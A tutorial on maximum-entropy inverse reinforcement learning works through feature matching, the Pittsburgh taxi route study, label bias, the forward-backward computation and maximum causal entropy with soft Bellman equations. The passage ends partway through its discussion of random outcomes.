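# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, from exact feature counts to Guided Cost Learning and AIRL

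## What has to be learned, and from what data

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent might take in each situation, and the aim is to find one that would lead an agent pursuing it to act as the demonstrator did. The demonstrator, often called the "expert", can be a taxi driver, a helicopter pilot or another program. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out early algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). By then, economists had spent more than a decade on dynamic discrete choice, a closely related approach to inferring people's preferences from the decisions they make over time. Rawat and Rust survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

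In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced the version that most later work builds on, and tested it on the route choices of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Researchers in this field often make two claims together that need separate evidence: that a method reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, and that it has recovered a reward that would still produce sensible behaviour in a different environment.

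### A driver choosing routes

Ziebart and colleagues modeled the Pittsburgh road network by treating each road segment as a **state** (s), the situation the driver is in at one moment. An **action** (a) is a choice available in that state, here which way to go at the next intersection. Their map had over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions.

The **dynamics**, P(s'|s,a), are the probabilities of reaching each next state s' after taking action a in state s. They are trivial on a road map, because turning left puts the car on one particular street. They matter more when an action can have several outcomes. In the grid experiments of *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), each attempted move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction.

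A **policy**, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state; it is the driver's habits written down. A **trajectory** (τ) is one complete sequence of states and actions, here one trip. Its probability is a product of alternating factors:

p(τ) = P(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

The driver determines only the π factors, while the rest describe the environment. Much of the later difficulty comes from separating the two.

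The **reward**, r(s,a), scores a single step. For a driver, most rewards are negative, such as those for lost time, burnt fuel or a stressful turn across traffic. Some papers use cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed. A **discount factor** γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. The discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory is the return, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected return. For trips that end at a destination, one can set γ to 1, which removes the discounting.

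Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from trajectories, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and searches for a good policy, usually by trial and error. As Kang (2026) stresses in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, the data contain states, actions and next states, but no rewards. The Pittsburgh researchers used GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers over twelve weeks and did not ask the drivers about their preferences, such as whether they avoided left turns. They cut the traces into about 13,000 trips, then discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy.

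### Why not just copy the driver?

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning on the recorded demonstrations to fit a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the state, without assuming that the demonstrator is pursuing a goal. Its known weakness is drift, in which small errors lead the policy into states the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples and makes larger errors.

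The argument for learning a reward instead of copying behaviour directly is that preferences depend less on circumstances than behaviour does. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a city driver. A clone of the driver learns to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection missing from the data. A learner that has picked up the driver's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets that aren't in the data. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) cites a four-legged robot whose footstep planner carried over to new terrain because its designers had learned a reward for footsteps rather than the footsteps themselves.

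Economists estimate preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rate has varied so little that a model of past behaviour alone could not predict the effect of a cut. Rawat and Rust describe how economists estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under the high tax and then simulated their choices under other rates. In the simulation, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol increased revenue and reduced emissions.

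Rewards are also hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng, both competent drivers, said they could not confidently specify one for "driving well", because it would need exact weights on following distance, speed, lane choice and other factors. The same difficulty motivated the largest published application. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports that a learned reward improved route quality by 16–24% worldwide. According to Rawat and Rust, the model had 360 million parameters and drew on 110 million trips.

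Some direct evidence suggests that learning a reward also takes less data than copying actions. In their grid world, Abbeel and Ng compared their reward-based method with a policy that repeated the demonstrator's action in familiar states and moved at random in the rest. The reward-based method came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories, while the copying policy needed far more. But the reward-based method could also plan with the exact dynamics, whereas the copying policy had only the demonstrations, so part of the gap comes from that extra information.

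### Features, and why matching them is enough to imitate

With 300,000 states, learning a separate reward for each is infeasible. The usual approach is to describe each step by a short list of **features**, φ(s,a), and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a). Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn, so they had only 22 weights to learn.

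A **feature count**, f(τ), is the sum of a feature's values along one trajectory (discounted if γ is below 1), such as the miles of motorway or the number of left turns on a trip. A **feature expectation**, μ(π), is the average feature count over the trajectories that a policy produces. Averaging the feature counts of the recorded trips gives an estimate of the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E.

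Take an invented driver with three routes to the airport and two features.

| Route | Miles | Left turns |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 4 |

Suppose she takes A on half her trips and B on the other half. Her feature expectations are 8 miles and 4 left turns.

Abbeel and Ng observed that any policy with the demonstrator's feature expectations earns the demonstrator's reward, even though nobody knows what that reward is. The proof takes two lines:

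expected return of π = E[Σ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ,aₜ)] = θ · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ)] = θ·μ(π)

so if μ(π) = μ_E, then θ·μ(π) = θ·μ_E, whatever θ may be.

A second driver, who always takes route C, illustrates this. If the penalty is 1 per mile and 0.5 per left turn, the first driver's total alternates between 11 and 9, averaging 10, and the second driver's total is 10 on every trip. If the penalty per left turn is 3 instead, both drivers average 20. When the match is only approximate and the weight vector has length at most 1, a distance of ε between the two sets of feature expectations changes the expected return by at most ε.

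The result assumes that the true reward is linear in the chosen features. If drivers dislike cobbled streets and no feature records cobbles, a policy can match every feature count and still drive on them. Abbeel and Ng show that the resulting loss grows in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features miss.

The method also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of μ_E. Abbeel and Ng prove that, for k features scaled between 0 and 1, 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) trajectories are enough to come within ε of the demonstrator's return with probability 1−δ. With 22 features, γ = 0.99, 95% confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, this is about 30,000 trajectories. That is a worst-case figure, and much less data has been enough in practice. In a highway simulator, Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles, some of them deliberately bad, for two minutes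 each, and the method produced a recognisable imitation of all five.

### Two ambiguities

That proof does not show that the algorithm recovers θ. Abbeel and Ng say their guarantee depends on matching feature expectations, not on finding the true reward. In one of their five driving styles, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, and the learned policy did the same, with a nearly identical collision rate. The fitted weights were +0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane, and about −0.01 for driving off the road on either side. Abbeel and Ng found their weights generally intuitive, and the middle-lane weight is. But going by these weights, if roadworks closed the middle lane, the car would leave the road rather than change lanes. The demonstrator never entered the other lanes or left the road, so the recording provided no basis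 for ranking those options.

The first ambiguity is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. In the strict sense, a reward explains the demonstrations if no policy earns more than the demonstrator under it, meaning θ·μ_E ≥ θ·μ(π) for every π. Setting θ to zero always satisfies this, since every policy then earns nothing. If a reward satisfies it, so does double that reward, and so does a reward changed by shaping, which moves reward between states without changing the optimal policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate harmless differences between rewards, which never alter the best policy, from differences that do alter it, though perhaps only in states the demonstrator never visited. Differences in the off-road weights are harmful because they alter the best policy.

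The second ambiguity is that different policies can have the same feature expectations. In the earlier airport example, alternating between A and B gives the same feature expectations as always taking C. In general, tossing a coin before each trip to choose between two policies gives feature expectations that lie between theirs, so many different mixtures can usually produce the same averages. Matching the demonstrator's feature expectations is therefore not enough to determine a policy.

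Ziebart and colleagues settle this second question with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random choice is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The maximum-entropy principle is to choose the highest-entropy probability distribution that fits the known facts, because any other builds in a preference that the facts do not support. Gleave and Toyer also mention a justification based on prediction. If an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those that fit the facts, the maximum-entropy choice minimizes the expected log loss (a standard penalty for misplaced confidence).

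For the airport trips, always taking C has an entropy of 0 bits, and alternating between A and B has 1 bit. Taking each route a third of the time also averages 8 miles and 4 left turns, and it has 1.58 bits, the most possible with three routes, so the principle selects it. The driver never took C, but the method uses only the two averages, which don't capture that fact. Adding a third feature that marks route C would fix this, so the result depends heavily on the choice of features.

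The first ambiguity remains. If a mile and a left turn have the same cost, the three routes have equal reward, whatever that cost is. The maximum-entropy model assigns equal probability to routes with equal reward, so costs of 1, 5 and 0 all give each route a probability of one third. Summaries often blur this point. Gammelli and colleagues, for instance, describe the method as seeking a distribution over reward functions, although the entropy in their equations is that of a distribution over trajectories.

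### How to judge a learned reward

A policy can imitate the demonstrations closely even when the learned reward is nonsensical, so the reward needs a separate test. In a **retraining test**, one freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch, and scores that policy by the true reward. The all-zeros reward is consistent with every demonstration, but it fails this test because it gives the new policy nothing to learn. A **transfer test** is a retraining test under changed dynamics, such as a closed bridge, a heavier robot arm, or a more slippery floor.

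Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the transfer test into a formula. Write π(r,P) for the best policy under reward r and dynamics P, and J for expected return as measured by the true reward under P. For a learned reward r̂, the shortfall is

J(π(r,P)) − J(π(r̂,P))

A shortfall of zero means that training on the learned reward worked as well as training on the real one. (Villin and colleagues include an entropy bonus in J and take the worst shortfall over a whole set of dynamics.) If P is the demonstrator's own dynamics, this becomes the plain retraining test, which is considerably easier to pass. The middle-lane weights would probably pass it, since they would reward a new policy for staying in the middle lane of the same highway, but they would fail if that lane were closed. Villin and colleagues point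 out that demonstrations under a single set of dynamics only partly determine the reward, so success in a transfer test should not be expected by default.

Both tests require the true reward, which an experimenter knows only if they wrote it. In practice, that means using a simulated task with an artificial demonstrator. No such reward exists for the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, so Ziebart and colleagues held back 7,403 trips and checked how well the model predicted each route from its start and end points. This mainly tests imitation, though it goes slightly beyond that because a new destination creates a slightly different decision problem on the same map.

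## Fitting the reward exactly when the dynamics are known

The maximum-entropy principle selects one distribution over trips from the many that match a driver's feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues derived a short formula for that distribution when the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that each action leads to one known next state, as a turn does on a road map. The formula has one weight per feature, and those weights are the learned reward.

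### From matched averages to a formula

Write p(τ) for the probability of trajectory τ. The problem is to choose p so as to

maximize −Σ p(τ) log p(τ)
subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = μ_E and Σ p(τ) = 1

where the sums run over all possible trajectories. The standard method for a constrained problem is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. Let θ be the multipliers for the feature constraints, one per feature, and λ the multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero gives

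−log p(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0

so p(τ) is proportional to exp(θ·f(τ)). Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1:

p(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ))

Z is the **partition function**, the sum of exponentiated reward over all possible trajectories. The problem did not include a reward, and θ·f(τ) appears only because each feature constraint has a multiplier, but it has exactly the form of the linear reward that Abbeel and Ng assumed.

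A trajectory whose reward is higher than another's by Δ is e^Δ times as likely. The route with the highest reward is therefore the most probable, but the others keep some probability. This fits real drivers, whose route choices vary. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the same taxi drivers, cites an earlier study in which only 35% of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. In the paper's own survey, 21 students chose among seven routes between two familiar places, and no route got more than eight votes.

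### Finding the weights

The formula leaves θ open. The right θ is the one at which the model's feature expectations equal μ_E, and it is also the θ that makes the recorded trips most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = θ·μ_E − log Z(θ)

The demonstrations enter only through μ_E, so two datasets with the same average feature counts give the same fit. Differentiating log Z gives Σ f(τ) exp(θ·f(τ))/Z, which is the model's own feature expectation. The gradient is therefore

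∇L(θ) = μ_E − E_p[f(τ)]

or the demonstrated feature expectation minus the model's. If the model's trips contain more left turns than the driver's, the gradient for left turns is negative, and a step along it lowers the reward for turning left. The process stops when the two averages agree.

Gradient ascent on L cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum. The second derivative of L is minus the covariance of the feature counts under the model, which is never positive, so L has either a single peak or a flat ridge of equally good weights. Each recorded trip has its own start and destination, and hence its own Z, but Ziebart and colleagues assume that the weights don't depend on the destination, so they can add up the gradients from thousands of trips to learn one set of weights.

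The two terms of the gradient need very different information. The first is an average over recordings and requires no knowledge of the environment. The second is an average over everything the model might do, which can be rewritten as

E_p[f(τ)] = Σ D(s,a) φ(s,a)

where D(s,a) is the expected number of times that the model takes action a in state s. These visit frequencies depend on which states follow which, so this is where the dynamics enter. On a road network they also have a practical meaning. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route-choice research, note that multiplying them by the number of travellers making the same trip gives the expected traffic on each road.

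### Three routes, worked in full

Take three routes from a station to a hospital that differ only in how many rough road segments they contain: one, two and three. Of 100 recorded trips, 70 use route 1, 20 use route 2 and 10 use route 3. The only feature is the number of rough segments, and its demonstrated average is

μ_E = 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.4

At θ = 0 the three routes are equally likely, and the model's expected number of rough segments per trip is 2.0. The gradient is 1.4 − 2.0 = −0.6, so θ must decrease. Adding the full gradient to θ at each step gives the following sequence.

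| Step | θ | Model's expected rough segments | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | −0.60 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 1.62 | −0.22 |
| 2 | −0.82 | 1.51 | −0.11 |
| 3 | −0.93 | 1.46 | −0.06 |
| Limit | −1.06 | 1.40 | 0 |

With only one feature, algebra gives the limit directly. If x = e^θ, the three routes have exponentiated rewards x, x² and x³. The condition (x + 2x² + 3x³)/(x + x² + x³) = 1.4 reduces to 1.6x² + 0.6x − 0.4 = 0, whose positive solution is x ≈ 0.3465. Then θ ≈ −1.06 and Z ≈ 0.3465 + 0.1201 + 0.0416 ≈ 0.508. Dividing each term by Z gives probabilities of about 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08.

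The model matches the average of 1.4 but not the 70/20/10 split. With a single weight, each extra rough segment multiplies a route's probability by the same factor, here about 0.35. In the recorded trips, the factor is 0.29 from route 1 to route 2 and 0.50 from route 2 to route 3, and no single weight can produce both. The recorded split has the same average as the model's, but its entropy is lower (1.157 bits against 1.164), so the maximum-entropy principle selects the model's split.

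Under the strict definition of inverse reinforcement learning, any negative weight explains a driver who prefers smooth roads. The estimate θ ≈ −1.06 is more specific, since doubling θ would raise the probability of route 1 from 68% to 88%, which would not fit the data. But the formula gets this precision by fixing the amount of randomness in the driver's choices. Tran and colleagues write the model with an explicit noise scale that divides the reward. A weight of −1.06 at noise scale 1 and a weight of −2.12 at noise scale 2 give identical probabilities, so the data determine only how much the driver dislikes rough roads relative to how erratic the driver is.

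Some weights remain undetermined. If all three routes cross the same toll bridge, the bridge multiplies every route's exponentiated reward and Z by the same factor, which cancels, so the bridge's weight can be anything. The reward weights are unique only if no feature, and no weighted combination of features, has the same total on every available trajectory. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method as giving a unique set of weights, which is true only under this condition.

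The fit can also fail to converge. If all 100 trips had used route 1, the demonstrated average would be 1.0, which no finite weight reproduces, so gradient ascent would keep decreasing θ forever. The usual remedy is regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small but leaves a slight mismatch in the averages. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues penalize the square of each weight. They had added many specialized features and warned that, with enough of them, the model could reproduce the training trips exactly and overfit.

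### Computing the gradient without listing routes

Three routes are easy to list, but a city has too many to list. If a driver passes 30 junctions in a row, each with two roads leading to the next, there are 60 roads and 2³⁰ routes, more than a billion. Each additional junction doubles the number of routes but adds only two roads.

The calculation doesn't need to list every route because routes share roads. Rewards add along a route, so their exponentials multiply, and a shared stretch becomes a common factor in the sum: eᵃeᵇ + eᵃeᶜ = eᵃ(eᵇ + eᶜ). In the 30-junction example, Z is a product of 30 sums with two terms each. Ziebart and colleagues apply this factoring in two passes over the map, one backward from the destination and one forward from the start. They adapted the method from the forward-backward algorithm for conditional random fields, a family of models that label sequences such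 as the words of a sentence.

A small map of the three routes illustrates the passes. One road runs straight from the station to the hospital and has one rough segment. Another runs from the station to a junction and also has one rough segment. Two roads lead from the junction to the hospital, one with one rough segment and the other with two. At the fitted weight, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

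1. **Backward pass.** Set Z = 1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly update every other state with Z(s) = Σ exp(r(s,a)) · Z(s'), summing over the actions in s. Once the values settle, Z(s) is the total exponentiated reward of all ways to get from s to the destination. At the junction this is 0.3465 + 0.1201 = 0.4666. At the station it is 0.3465 + 0.3465 × 0.4666 = 0.508, the same Z as before.
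2. **Local action probabilities.** The probability of action a in state s is exp(r(s,a)) · Z(s') / Z(s). From the station, the driver goes direct with probability 0.68 and towards the junction with probability 0.32. At the junction, the smoother road has probability 0.74 and the rougher one 0.26.
3. **Forward pass.** Put a probability of 1 on the station and move it along the roads according to the local probabilities, one time step after another. The junction receives 0.32, which then divides into 0.24 and 0.08.
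4. **Visit frequencies.** Add up the probabilities over all time steps to get the expected number of uses of each road. Multiplying by the rough segments on each road gives 0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.08 × 2 = 1.40.
5. **Gradient step.** Subtract this from μ_E, move θ along the difference, and repeat from step 1 with the new rewards. At the fitted weight the difference is zero.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* uses these starting values, and *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes the same ones for the original method. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* also replaces steps 2 to 4 with a shortcut. A forward pass sums the exponentiated reward of every path from the start to each state. The expected use of a road is then the forward total at its beginning, times the road's exponentiated reward, times the backward total at its end, divided by Z. For the road from the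 station to the junction, that is 1 × 0.3465 × 0.4666 / 0.508 = 0.32, as before.

Each sweep handles every action once, and the number of sweeps equals the length of the longest trajectory considered. On the Pittsburgh map, each sweep takes about 900,000 small calculations, however many routes there are. A new destination requires a new backward pass, and the whole procedure runs again after every change to θ, so large maps still require a lot of computation.

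### Loops and very small numbers

Real maps contain loops, which allow infinitely many routes. If circling a block multiplies a route's exponentiated reward by w, the routes with 0, 1, 2 and more laps contribute 1 + w + w² + …, which is finite only if w is below 1. A negative reward on every road keeps w below 1, but Ziebart and colleagues point out that Z can still diverge. For example, if three loops meet at a junction and each multiplies the exponentiated reward by 0.4, every extra lap can use any of the three, so the factor per lap is 1.2 and the sum is infinite. They add that the best-fitting weights always give a finite Z if the demonstrated trips all end. But a search that starts at θ = 0 starts with an infinite Z, because every route then has weight 1. Ziebart and colleagues therefore limited the length of the paths they considered.

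Even a finite Z can be too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. A trip with a total reward of −800 has an exponentiated reward of about 10⁻³⁴⁷, which standard double-precision numbers round to zero, and the local probabilities become zero divided by zero. Large positive rewards cause the opposite failure, overflow. Snoswell and colleagues recommend storing logarithms instead. To add numbers whose logarithms are x₁, x₂ and so on, take the largest, c, and compute

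log Σ exp(xᵢ) = c + log Σ exp(xᵢ − c)

The largest term inside the sum is now exactly 1, so it can neither overflow nor vanish. Writing V(s) for log Z(s), the backward pass becomes

V(s) = log Σ exp(r(s,a) + V(s'))

An ordinary route planner uses almost the same update, but with a maximum in place of the log of summed exponentials. Economists independently derived the version with the log. In their recursive logit model of route choice, the driver adds a random personal taste to each option at a junction and picks the best one. According to Tran and colleagues, the driver's choices have the same probabilities as in the maximum-entropy model if the random tastes are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution, a bell-like curve.

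### Label bias

Some rival methods in 2008 also assigned probabilities to actions, but separately in each state. They computed Q*(s,a), the total reward of the best route that begins with action a in state s, and made the probability of a proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)). Ziebart and colleagues argued that this distorts the probabilities of whole routes.

If the driver on the station map doesn't mind rough roads, the three routes have equal reward, and the maximum-entropy model gives each a probability of one third. In the best-route model, the two roads out of the station have equal value and get 50% each. The 50% that reaches the junction splits evenly again, so the direct route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each, only because of where the roads fork. On the return trip, all three roads leave from the hospital, so the best-route model gives each route one third.

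The distortion can reverse the ranking. Suppose the direct route has a reward of −1.2 and the two routes through the junction have rewards of −1.0 each. The best-route model gives the direct route 45% and the others about 27% each, so the worst route is the most probable. The maximum-entropy model gives 29% to the direct route and 35% to each of the others. A learner that fits the best-route model to a driver's choices has to learn an inaccurate reward to compensate.

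The name "label bias" comes from language processing. In 2001 Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, in *Conditional Random Fields*, described it in models that read a sequence and pick each next state from the current one. Their example is a model for distinguishing "rib" from "rob". After the letter r, the model enters one of two branches, each with only one way to continue. All the probability that enters a branch must continue along it, so the second letter, the only one that differs between the words, has no effect on the result. They fixed this by scoring whole sequences and normalizing once over all of them, as the maximum-entropy model does with Z.

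Step 2 of the algorithm sets probabilities state by state without introducing bias, and Tran and colleagues show why. Each local probability is exp(r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)). When these are multiplied along a route, every intermediate V appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels, leaving the exponentiated reward of the route divided by Z. The best-route model is biased because it values each state by its best onward route alone, while V includes all onward routes. With equal rewards, the best way onward from the junction is no better than the direct road, so under that model the probability of heading to the junction is one half. V at the junction is higher by log 2 because there are two ways onward, which raises the probability to two thirds.

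Whether a third each is right depends on the roads. If the two routes through the junction separate only for the last hundred metres, most drivers would regard them as one route, and 50/25/25 would describe their choices better. Tran and colleagues list this as a known weakness of the basic model, since routes that share roads are partly the same option. Transport researchers have developed corrections, including models that let the amount of randomness differ from road to road. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, gives another, independent reason to avoid the best-route model. The search for its weights can end at a poor set because the function being maximised can have more than one peak.

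### The Pittsburgh taxi study

The Pittsburgh recordings covered over 100,000 miles driven by 25 drivers with between one month and 40 years of experience. Ziebart and colleagues trained on 20% of the usable trips and tested on the remaining 7,403. During training, they summed over a fixed set of reasonably good paths for each trip rather than every possible path. This was faster and left out most loops, but it meant Z was exact only for that set.

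The researchers measured how much of the predicted route's distance matched the real route on each test trip, and how often the match was at least 90%. They also compared the average log-probability that the models assigned to the drivers' actual routes.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
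| Best-route action model | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Lowest-cost route with that model's weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The fastest-route model involves no learning and relies on estimated speeds. Maximum margin planning chooses weights so that the demonstrated route is better than every alternative by a clear margin. This works poorly for drivers who don't always take the same route. It also gives no probabilities.

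Maximum entropy came first on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report the differences as statistically significant. Most of the improvement over the fastest route, though, comes from learning weights at all. Using the weights from the best-route action model in an ordinary route planner already gains 5.4 of the 6.4 percentage points, which leaves about one point for the maximum-entropy fit. The advantage is clearer in the probabilities, where label bias should do its damage. A difference of 1.06 in average log-probability means that the maximum-entropy model made the drivers' routes nearly three times as likely, on a geometric average. (The paper's table describes these as withheld trips, while its text describes them as training trips.)

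The learned weights look sensible, though there is no true reward to check them against. They include a fixed penalty equivalent to 1.4 seconds of driving time for every road segment, which discourages routes made up of many short streets.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* reported higher scores, with 82.6% of the distance matched and 61.0% of trips at least 90% matched. Ziebart and colleagues added features for the time of day, the day of the week, accidents, congestion and closures, plus a separate feature for each road segment. They also reversed the split, training on 80% of the trips and testing on 20%, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the extra features alone. A test on 55,725 individual turns gives better evidence about the traffic and time features. Accuracy was 91.0% without them and 93.2% with them.

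The same paper compares the reward-based model with models that copy past behavior, predicting each turn from what drivers with the same destination had done at that intersection. The copying models were 85.8% accurate when the whole city was treated as one destination. Accuracy fell to 59.3% when the city was divided into four million destination cells, even though a driver's destination affects the route, because hardly any recorded trips matched both the intersection and the cell. The reward-based model can use the exact destination without this problem because its weights are the same for all destinations.

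The totals from the backward pass can also help predict where a driver is heading. For a driver who has gone from A to B, the probability of a destination is proportional to Z(B→destination) / Z(A→destination), multiplied by how common that destination is. The ratio is small when the driver has been moving away from the destination, because few good routes to it pass through B. After a tenth of the trip, the prediction was off by 6.7 km, compared with 7.7 km for the best competing system. By four fifths of the trip, both were off by about 4 km.

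The algorithm as Ziebart and colleagues printed it in 2008 did poorly in a later test in another city. Snoswell and colleagues used 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, Portugal, on a map of 292,604 road segments with 14 features. Their own version of the two passes, which computes the visit frequencies exactly for all paths up to a fixed length, predicted routes better than a model that always takes the shortest path. The 2008 algorithm did far worse than the shortest-path model and performed much like a model with random weights. They attribute the failure to the printed algorithm's use of approximate visit frequencies. They prove this error for a case with random outcomes, but Porto's roads are deterministic. The method had worked well in Pittsburgh, where Ziebart and colleagues trained it on a restricted set of sensible paths, which may have hidden the problem. Anyone implementing the method can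 check for the error on a map small enough to list every route, by comparing the expected feature counts from the two passes with those from the list.

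## Handling actions with random outcomes

A driver who knows the map can choose the whole route, but a robot on a slippery floor or a helicopter in gusty wind chooses only its actions, and chance partly determines what happens next. The recorded trajectories then reflect both preference and luck, and a learner that can't separate the two will get the reward wrong. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation to handle this in 2008 and developed a better method in 2010.

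### The 2008 approximation

Ziebart and colleagues began by imagining that all the dice have been rolled in advance. Let o be one complete set of rolls, listing the next state for every action in every state. Given o, the environment is deterministic, so the exponential formula applies, with a partition function Z(θ,o) that depends on the rolls. Averaging over the rolls gives

p(τ) = Σ P(o) · exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ,o)

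where the sum runs over every o that is consistent with τ. This is hopeless to compute. With 100 state-action pairs and two outcomes for each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets of rolls, each with its own Z. The researchers therefore assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every o. The formula then shrinks to

p(τ) ≈ exp(θ·f(τ)) · Π P(s'|s,a) / Z(θ)

which is the deterministic score of a trajectory multiplied by the probabilities of its transitions. Call this the path model.

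### A bias towards risk

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives +2 or −2 with equal chance, so its expected reward is also 0. The path model scores the three possible trajectories as follows.

| Trajectory | Chance, given the action | exp(reward) | Weight | Probability under the path model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
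| Safe, pays 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21% |
| Risky, pays +2 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 78% |
| Risky, pays −2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 1% |

The two risky trajectories have a combined weight of 3.76, against 1 for the safe one, so the model gives the risky action a probability of 79%, although the agent gains nothing by it on average. The model also gives winning a probability of 78%, which no policy can achieve, because even an agent that always gambles wins only half the time.

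The product P · exp(r) equals exp(r + log P), so the path model treats an unlikely outcome as one the agent can choose, with a penalty of −log P subtracted from its reward. For a coin toss the penalty is 0.69, much smaller than a prize of 2. The losing outcome hardly affects the choice because its exponentiated reward is close to zero. Raising the loss from 2 to 100 lowers the expected reward of gambling to −49, but the path model still assigns gambling a probability of 79%.

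Gleave and Toyer give an example with two routes to a goal worth +1. The long route always reaches the goal, while the shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. For a small enough discount factor, the path model prefers the shortcut, because the delay on the long route lowers its discounted reward by more than the 0.69 (ln 2) that the model subtracts for the shortcut's 50% chance of reaching the goal.

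In the first gamble, the assumption that Z doesn't vary is badly wrong, because Z(θ,o) is 8.39 if the roll is lucky and 1.14 if it is unlucky. Without the approximation, the formula does pick the risky action half the time, but that is because it describes an agent that sees the roll before choosing. Such an agent gambles mostly when the roll is lucky, so it wins 88% of its gambles.

### Maximum causal entropy

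An agent has to choose before it sees the result. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, built this restriction into the entropy itself. **Causal entropy** is the randomness of the action choices alone, each given only what the agent knows at that moment:

H(A‖S) = Σ H(aₜ | s₀…sₜ, a₀…aₜ₋₁) = E[−Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The second form holds for a policy that depends only on the current state. Discounting multiplies the term for step t by γᵗ.

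If the agent tosses a coin between the safe and the risky action, the causal entropy is 1 bit. Ordinary conditional entropy, which takes all the states as given, including later ones, is 0 bits, because the final state reveals which action the agent took. The entropy of the whole trajectory is 1.5 bits, because the agent takes the risky action half the time and its random outcome adds 1 bit. Choosing a policy by trajectory entropy creates another bias, which Gleave and Toyer warn about. Even if every payoff were zero, the best policy would take the risky action two thirds of the time, because its random outcome adds entropy.

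The new problem is to find the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations, with the dynamics held fixed. As before, the constraints bring in multipliers θ, which become reward weights. At a single state, the policy that maximizes Σ π(a|s)·(Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), and the maximum it reaches is log Σ exp(Q(s,a)). Working backward from the last step gives the soft Bellman equations:

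Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')
V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a))
π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. Q is the value of taking action a in state s, and V is the value of the state. Both include a bonus for later randomness in the agent's choices. The resulting policy is soft-optimal, meaning it maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of its actions. The equations are a softened form of value iteration, a standard method for finding an optimal policy.

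In the gamble, the agent collects its payoff in the state it reaches, so V is 2 after a win, −2 after a loss and 0 after the safe action. Q(risky) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0, and Q(safe) is also 0. V at the start is log 2, so each action has probability exp(0 − log 2) = ½. When the loss is 100 instead of 2, Q(risky) is −49 and the agent practically never gambles.

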